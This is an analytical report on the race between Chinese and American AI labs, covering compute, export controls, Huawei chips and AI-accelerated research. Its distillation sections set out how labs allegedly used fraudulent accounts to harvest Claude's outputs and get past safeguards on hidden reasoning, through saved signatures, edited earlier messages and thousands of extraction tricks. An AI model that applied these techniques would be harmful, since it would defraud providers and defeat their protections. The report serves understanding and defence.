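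The strongest evidence for Chinese efficiency is on the cost of running models. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which measures companies' use of AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. This is one vendor's figure, and a low price doesn't prove efficiency. In the first half of 2025, for example, Z.ai was selling API access at slightly below cost. Its margin on that business has since risen to 24.6%, helped by an 80% fall since January in the cost of producing a token and a doubling of its average price. The fall in cost is good evidence that Z.ai has become more efficient, which benefits buyers. It doesn't show that Z.ai can reach the frontier on a tenth of the budget, since that depends mostly on experiments and training.

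DeepSeek also published MLA and GRPO, so OpenAI or Anthropic could use them right away. Published efficiency gains lower costs for the whole industry but don't narrow the gap between Chinese and US labs.

### Copying published advances

Reproducing a discovery takes fewer resources than making it, partly because the follower already knows it can be done. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small team of academics who knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold used perhaps half the compute and scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

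Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. If these figures are right, R1 took about a tenth of the compute.

But the rich labs can copy too, and may do it faster. Epoch heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Researchers move in both directions between rich and poor labs, and the open Chinese models are the easiest to study. Epoch also points out that if copying could replace research, MiniMax and Z.ai wouldn't need to spend so much on experiments.

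Epoch also objects that even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need about three months for a new training run. This now looks too pessimistic, because post-training an existing model can be quicker. Tang said Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 with only a month of post-training. According to the company, the new model completed over 50% more coding jobs from start to finish. Tang said this was a better use of limited compute than adding parameters, which would have brought little improvement.

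Copying probably explains much of why Chinese labs trail by months and not years, but it can't put them ahead, because there has to be something to copy. Training on rivals' outputs has the same limit. Epoch AI thinks such training helps poorer labs more than either invention or copying, but guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. A Chinese lead would therefore most likely need a major invention or many more chips.

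### Export controls, rented chips and smuggling

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The main exception in 2026 was Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. Under a deal between President Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, the chips passed through the US so the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

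Few of the H200 chips ever arrived. In July, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company reportedly had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Beijing refused most deliveries, which Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributes to its wish to build demand for Chinese chips. On 17 November, Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China, although it still had American approval (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

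Chinese labs can also rent chips abroad, so a lab in Beijing can train a model in a Malaysian data centre without any chips entering China. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US bans from export to China. The report does not describe the signs, so the claim is hard to assess. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, says the training may have happened abroad.

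On 19 November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in a rule to stop companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American buyers.

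"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it about 16,000 units. The threshold is about 750 H100s, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Splitting the work between data centres doesn't avoid the threshold, because the rule adds together sites that operate as one network.

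The rule could hurt Chinese labs more than the end of H200 sales would, but it is too recent to have affected the December rankings. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule's effect also depends heavily on enforcement, since it applies only to exporters who know who the customers are.

The enforcement record is not encouraging. Members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into Nvidia chips diverted through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Smuggling is hard to measure, so any estimate of China's total compute is uncertain.

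### Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading Chinese alternative to American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 of 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, each much more powerful. In computing power, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% if the errors in the estimate all run in Huawei's favour.

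The comparison uses Nvidia's worldwide sales, so it exaggerates the difference between the two countries' AI labs. It also leaves out other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Still, an H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the 200,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent could have bought would have equalled nearly a quarter of Huawei's annual output.

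Huawei's main problem is memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch's estimate of this year's production shows how Huawei is coping:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
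| Ascend 910C | Samsung HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would be equivalent to just under a million H100s, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as China could supply, its output would be only 11% of Nvidia's.

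The 1% figure is a minimum because it excludes chips with slower memory. Each of those chips does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, and together they make up roughly two-fifths of Huawei's compute this year. Huawei's published plans include no more of these chips after the 950PR, but plans can change when memory is scarce. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, which is less than Nvidia is making now.

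Manufacturing is also slow. An Ascend processor made by SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at Taiwan's TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates quoted by Tom's Hardware.

Ascend chips have so far been more useful for running models than for training them. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Z.ai says it serves customers on domestic chips at a scale of 100,000 cards, and that such chips now work but may not yet be economical. Serving customers on Huawei chips frees Nvidia chips for research, so the Nvidia shortage mostly affects training and experiments, which a lab needs to get ahead.

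### AI that speeds up AI research

The leading labs now use their own models to do research, which could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same. In April, Epoch AI thought this effect was noticeable but not yet decisive. The best evidence since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

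METR examined Anthropic's data for 11 weeks between August and October and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. The evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence for how much. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other labs' models.

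If the pace has doubled, individual researchers must have sped up much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. (Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment.) A model's capability depends on both training compute and the quality of the algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. A simple model of research treats labour and experiment compute as equally important:

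speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra adjusts for new ideas becoming harder to find and estimates about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

By the same formula, a lab with as much labour as a rival but a tenth of the experiment compute would improve its algorithms only 32% as fast (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). It could compensate with ten times the labour, but if the extra labour came from AI agents, they would need chips too. Chinese labs have not fallen behind nearly as fast as this implies. Either experiment compute matters less than the formula assumes, or the labs get much of their progress from other people's discoveries.

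If the leader sped up, the measured lag would also be slow to reflect it. Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind the American leader, which then doubles its pace while the Chinese lab keeps its own. A year later, the Chinese lab would match a model the leader had nine months earlier, so the lag would have grown by only three months. But at its unchanged pace, the Chinese lab would need another 18 months to reach the level the leader had at the end of that year.

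This hasn't happened so far. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, yet Britain's AI Security Institute measured shorter lags in 2026 than in 2025. One possible reason is that Chinese labs sped up too, since they also use AI to write code and run experiments. Another is that the fastest progress was in models that outsiders couldn't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos Preview, with no other change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. If so, the American lead grew over the summer without outsiders seeing it, and the gap has widened since October partly because those models were released. However, a burst of American releases would produce much the same pattern.

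Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, telling METR it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Chinese labs could reproduce reasoning models within months because OpenAI had released one, but they have much less to work from when a company keeps its research process private.

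## Distillation and fast-follower releases

Distillation is training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). A company can keep its research private, but anything its models write for customers can become training data for a rival. American labs and the US government blame distillation for much of China's progress in AI. Judging that claim requires knowing how much a student can learn this way and how strong the evidence is that Chinese labs have done it.

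### Copying probabilities and copying answers

The textbook version copies the teacher's probabilities. When a language model predicts the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. After the words "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

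L = Σ_i p_i × log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the teacher's probability for token i and q_i is the student's. The loss in this example is about 0.23, and it would be zero if the two models agreed on every token. The lab averages it over every position in a large body of text. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google published in 2015, the lab also flattens both sets of probabilities first, so that unlikely tokens count for more.

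The probabilities teach the student more than the answer alone would, because they show that Sydney is a more plausible wrong answer than Melbourne. But the lab needs all of the teacher's probabilities, which in practice means having its weights. A company that owns both models has the weights, and labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A rival that pays for access to a closed model gets text, with probabilities for a few tokens at most.

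So rivals collect the teacher's written answers and fine-tune the student on them. The loss is then

L = − Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability that the student gave to that token. This is the same calculation as in pre-training, with the teacher's answers in place of web pages.

Averaged over enough answers, this loss equals the probability-matching loss plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. With unlimited data, the two methods would therefore train the student toward the same result. With limited data, copying answers is less efficient because each answer shows only one choice at each position. For example, the answer "Canberra" doesn't show what probability the teacher gave "Sydney". Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for copying answers, but most people use it.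 American labs accuse Chinese labs of copying answers in this way.

### From prompts to a trained student

Most of what outsiders know about how labs do this at scale comes from Anthropic's February post and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, so this is one side's account.

Distillation starts with prompts, which a lab can write to target one skill. Anthropic gives the example of a request to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A lab can also reuse real conversations. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained on its replies.

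Next, the lab needs access to the teacher model. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so labs go through resellers known as transfer stations, which open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

Reasoning traces, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers, are the most valuable outputs to collect for distillation because they give the student model the steps behind an answer. In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, students trained on exact traces beat students trained on summaries (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

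American labs therefore hide the traces. Claude returns a "signature" that Anthropic's servers use to look up the full reasoning later in the same conversation. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures and got Claude to turn them back into readable text in new conversations. Another lab sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

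Captured traces need cleaning before a lab can train on them. According to Anthropic, Z.ai ran 770,609 exchanges over ten days in June through a pipeline in which Claude cleaned the traces. A lab then fine-tunes the student model on the cleaned traces and usually follows this with reinforcement learning, where it can use the teacher model again. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a written rubric to produce a reward signal for training. Xiaomi had Claude rebuild the coding environments from its users' past sessions so that it could train its own model in them.

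### What the student learns

The best-documented example was entirely open. DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Epoch AI compares their scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard competition maths) | MATH (easier competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
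| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Small distilled models score well below R1, and the gap varies by benchmark. The smallest keeps most of R1's score on MATH but gets only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing would get 25%. Apparently a small model can learn to solve school maths problems but can't hold much scientific knowledge. The table omits the Qwen models' scores before distillation, so it shows how far the distilled models fall short of R1 but not how much distillation improved them.

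Epoch estimates that, without distillation, a lab would need several times as much pre-training compute to reach the students' GPQA scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach their MATH scores. The two estimates are so far apart that neither is a good guide to general ability, so Epoch looks for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its makers also used methods other than distillation, so that saving is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. (Votes make weaker models look better than they are, as the Arena ratings showed.) Epoch bases its guess of a several-fold saving in compute on this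 evidence, which it calls patchy.

Distillation needs little data. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude, or about 7,700 for each of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. That is only 0.3% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3-Max, so distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training. It is plenty for post-training, though, where Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Epoch cites, thinks it could "meaningfully improve" a model.

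This also explains why distillation transfers broad knowledge badly. A few billion tokens of answers about code and mathematics cover only a tiny part of the teacher's training data. The student has to get its general knowledge from its own pre-training, and Epoch notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that depend on recalling facts.

Distillation is also weak at teaching skills that need practice. When a student model learns by copying a stronger model's solutions, its training data rarely include the situations its own mistakes lead to, so it gets few examples of how to recover from a wrong turn in a long coding job. Lambert argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A Chinese lab can get tasks and grading from Claude, but it still needs the chips to run its own model's attempts.

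Distillation may also help more on public benchmarks than elsewhere. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro heavily on American models' answers, that would explain why its pattern of scores in CAISI's tests resembled GPT-5.4 mini's, since OpenAI's mini models also learn from larger ones. But any two models of similar strength might show the same pattern, so the resemblance is at most weak evidence of distillation.

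Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs had collected. It also found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that contain little about either. Anthropic published no figures for these experiments, so they don't show whether the saving is, say, threefold or sixfold.

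A lab that distills from several teacher models, or adds its own reinforcement learning, could produce a model that outperforms any one of its teachers on some tasks, although Rowe (2026), in *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*, repeats the usual point that a student can't overtake its teacher. Catching up cheaply also leaves more money and chips for original research, which is why Epoch thinks catching up makes it easier to leap ahead later.

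### The accusations

American complaints about distillation date from early 2025, but they became much more specific in February 2026. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

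On 23 February, Anthropic accused three labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the labs from IP addresses, payment methods and other account data, and traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It also says it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

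The White House made its own accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation, mostly by actors in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios also said the distilled copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

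In a June letter to the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Lawfare reports that Anthropic told the senators such attacks would help Chinese companies reach the hacking abilities of its Mythos Preview model sooner.

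On 22 July, a week after Kimi K3 launched, Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. He offered no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

The broadest accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) issued a joint cybersecurity advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and a smaller lab, StepFun. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also made the strongest claim so far about distillation's importance, calling it the core of these companies' development.

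Anthropic's September report covered seven labs and gave counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so daily averages make comparison easier:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
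| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two labs were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, and that the reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax runs it to collect users' conversations.

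Not every exchange produced a new training example. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had. Moonshot allegedly generated some of its exchanges by passing its customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests over ten days and says that Moonshot kept at least some of them for training. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with selected users of coding tools such as Claude Code. If this is true, anyone who tested those models through the labs' own services may sometimes have been testing Claude. This would not affect CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers.

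On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of involvement in a campaign to distill its models, saying that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes how users copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and got the model to transcribe it in another. OpenAI first noticed the activity in early July and saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI shut the operation down.

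That campaign was tiny compared with the ones Anthropic described, and it peaked after K3's launch. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, so most of what it collected can't have gone into that model, though it could have gone into K3.1 Pro.

### Replies and evidence

China's foreign ministry called the White House memo groundless the day after it appeared. The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer on 9 September, reported in the state-run Global Times by Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and that the US was applying a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese firms. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models.

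The accused labs have given few detailed answers. Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, who said Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused labs three months later.

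The best-known reply to Kratsios's accusation came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who joked on X that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reports reactions from researchers outside the company, who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output.

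Xian's joke doesn't rule out distillation, because Moonshot could have added Fable's answers during the last stage of post-training, even though it couldn't have pre-trained K3 in 15 days. MiniMax had switched to a new teacher model within a day. Still, two weeks is very little time to collect the data, clean it, train on it and test the result, and Z.ai needed a month of post-training for GLM-5.3. Fable probably contributed little to K3, if anything.

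Anthropic's own account supports this. It says that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Z.ai. Yet the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or has not published. But the older Opus models, which Moonshot had months to query, are a better basis for arguing that K3 owes a lot to Claude.

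The advisory has other problems. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, and Sonnet 4.5 came out later still. Some of the list may refer to DeepSeek's later updates to R1 and V3, but the dates still don't fit. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, although OpenAI lets anyone download it for free. These problems may come from careless drafting and don't show that the main accusation is false, but they suggest that readers can't rely on the list of models being precise.

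Outsiders can check almost none of this. Anthropic has published counts, descriptions of techniques and a few sample prompts, but no logs. OpenAI gave no technical basis for naming Moonshot and told CyberScoop that it was withholding more information for security reasons. The accusers also have an interest in making these claims. Anthropic supports export controls and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them.

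Even so, the labs probably did query American models on a very large scale. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all reported such campaigns, and OpenAI and Anthropic describe nearly the same method for recovering hidden reasoning. They also share information, so their accounts aren't fully independent. Much of Anthropic's detail is specific enough to embarrass the company if a lab could disprove it. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless but spent most of its statement defending the practice as normal.

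The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is much weaker. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a large campaign can produce a modest gain. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that none of the published figures measure how much of Chinese labs' progress came from distillation. Epoch's several-fold saving would make distillation an important help, but these labs also pre-train trillion-parameter models, invent their own attention methods and spend heavily on experiments. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by letting an outside group inspect its logs, as it let METR inspect its internal research data.

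Critics also accuse the American labs of a double standard, since those labs trained their own models on other people's writing. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had used. The complaint is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether distillation works or whether Moonshot did it. The copyright argument doesn't settle the matter either, because the American companies complain mainly about fraud and broken terms of service. The legal consequences for a company that builds on one of these models are a separate question.

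### Hiding the reasoning

American labs have since made their models much harder to copy. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning. From Fable 5.1, it also stops new API accounts from editing earlier messages in a conversation, a common way to trick the model into revealing its reasoning. Anthropic reported in October that distillers could collect 90% to 99% less data than before, according to EconoTimes.

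OpenAI published measures against the extraction of its models' hidden reasoning on 20 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). In its internal tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. According to O'Shei, the changes include scanning the instructions a model sends to outside software for leaked reasoning, and dropping the stored reasoning if a user edits an earlier message.

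The companies ran these tests themselves, and the tests probably cover mainly attacks they know about. A lab willing to try 12,000 variations will find attacks they don't know about. O'Shei also objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them to notice when an agent is going wrong.

When a lab hides its model's reasoning, competitors can still train on the model's answers, code and grading. Hiding the reasoning also protects only the labs that do it. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up on distilling Fable because of its safeguards and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, which Z.ai's staff considered easier targets.

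The new defences will help test the security agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development. If it is, Chinese models that finish post-training in the first half of 2027 should fall noticeably further behind. The gap has already widened since October, but the defences can explain little of that, because the labs had collected the data for their autumn models before most of the defences existed.

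### How fast Chinese labs follow

Comparing release dates shows how long a Chinese lab takes to match a particular American model. These pairs come from Epoch's index, CAISI's tests and the history of reasoning models:

| American model | Chinese match | Lag | What it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | First Chinese model to pass it, May 2024 | 14 months | Epoch's index |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Reasoning before answering |
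| o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months | Epoch's index |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI's overall points |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI's overall points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months | CAISI's hacking scale |

The o1 and o3 rows are the most informative because they separate copying an idea, which took four months, from scaling it up, which needs far more chips and took nine. The steady fall from nine months to four in the last four rows overstates the progress, because the final row covers only hacking and the others mix two different indexes.

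Distillation sets a minimum lag because a lab can't copy a model before it can use it. Collecting the data takes days or weeks, and post-training takes about a month, judging by GLM-5.3. With time for testing, a lab that relied on a rival's public models could hardly follow in less than two months. Actual lags are several times longer, so this minimum isn't what holds Chinese labs back. It still matters when American labs don't release their best models, because a lab that relies on distillation has to wait until a comparable model goes on sale. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

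### The case of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how much a lab can do without a new base model. It differs from GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released two months earlier, only by an extra month of post-training. By 10 September it was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index.

Its hacking ability got more attention. Z.ai had let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known security flaws, beating Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third behind those two on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn real flaws into working attacks.

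Those are Z.ai's figures, and the comparison with Fable is probably unfair. Anthropic sells Fable with strong safeguards against hacking, and Z.ai presumably had to test the version that customers get. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on American models to avoid this problem. But *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking. If Anthropic meant Mythos Preview, which came out in April, Z.ai had followed in about four months. The warning supports Anthropic's case for tougher measures against Chinese labs, but in making it Anthropic also conceded that a much cheaper model had matched its most closely guarded one.

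Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, and gave selected security companies access during that time. It presented the model as a tool for defenders, said that GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered free scans to maintainers of open-source software. Defenders had some reason to welcome this, because Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after American models refused to help. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the weights once they were public. The review could delay misuse by two weeks or lead Z.ai to train in better refusals, but Z.ai could not take the model back after release.

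The source of the improvement is disputed. Anthropic alleges that before the release, Z.ai's researchers turned public databases of security flaws into hacking challenges, had another American lab's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the solutions. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which may be part of the same campaign. Z.ai's account and Anthropic's could both be true, because a model that has studied copied solutions learns more from its own practice in controlled environments. If most of the gain came from practice, Z.ai can repeat it with more chips, but if most came from GPT-5.5's solutions, the next gain depends on finding another model to distill from that is both stronger and poorly protected against distillation.

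## The probability that a Chinese model takes first place

The probability depends on the ranking. Chinese models already hold first place in some rankings, but none has held it alone in a broad ranking of all models, and one is very unlikely to do so before the end of 2026. There is perhaps a 15% chance that a Chinese model leads Arena's main ranking for at least a day in 2027, and a much lower chance that one leads it for months.

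### What "first place" can mean

The easiest title to win is best open-weight model, and Chinese labs hold it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3 beat it on hacking tests a month later. Competition for this title is weaker because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private.

Chinese models have also come first on specialised tests. GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding in June, according to TNW. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, lists Kimi K3 first for 13 to 19 July on the front-end board, where users vote on web pages. In August, Z.ai reported a CyberGym score for GLM-5.3 slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). There are so many specialised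 tests that a Chinese model will probably lead at least one at almost any time.

These leads can disappear quickly. By the week of 16 to 22 November, K3 was 22nd on the front-end board, according to IT之家. The best Chinese model there, Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max, was ninth. It trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 73 points, which means voters would prefer Fable's page to Qwen's about 60% of the time.

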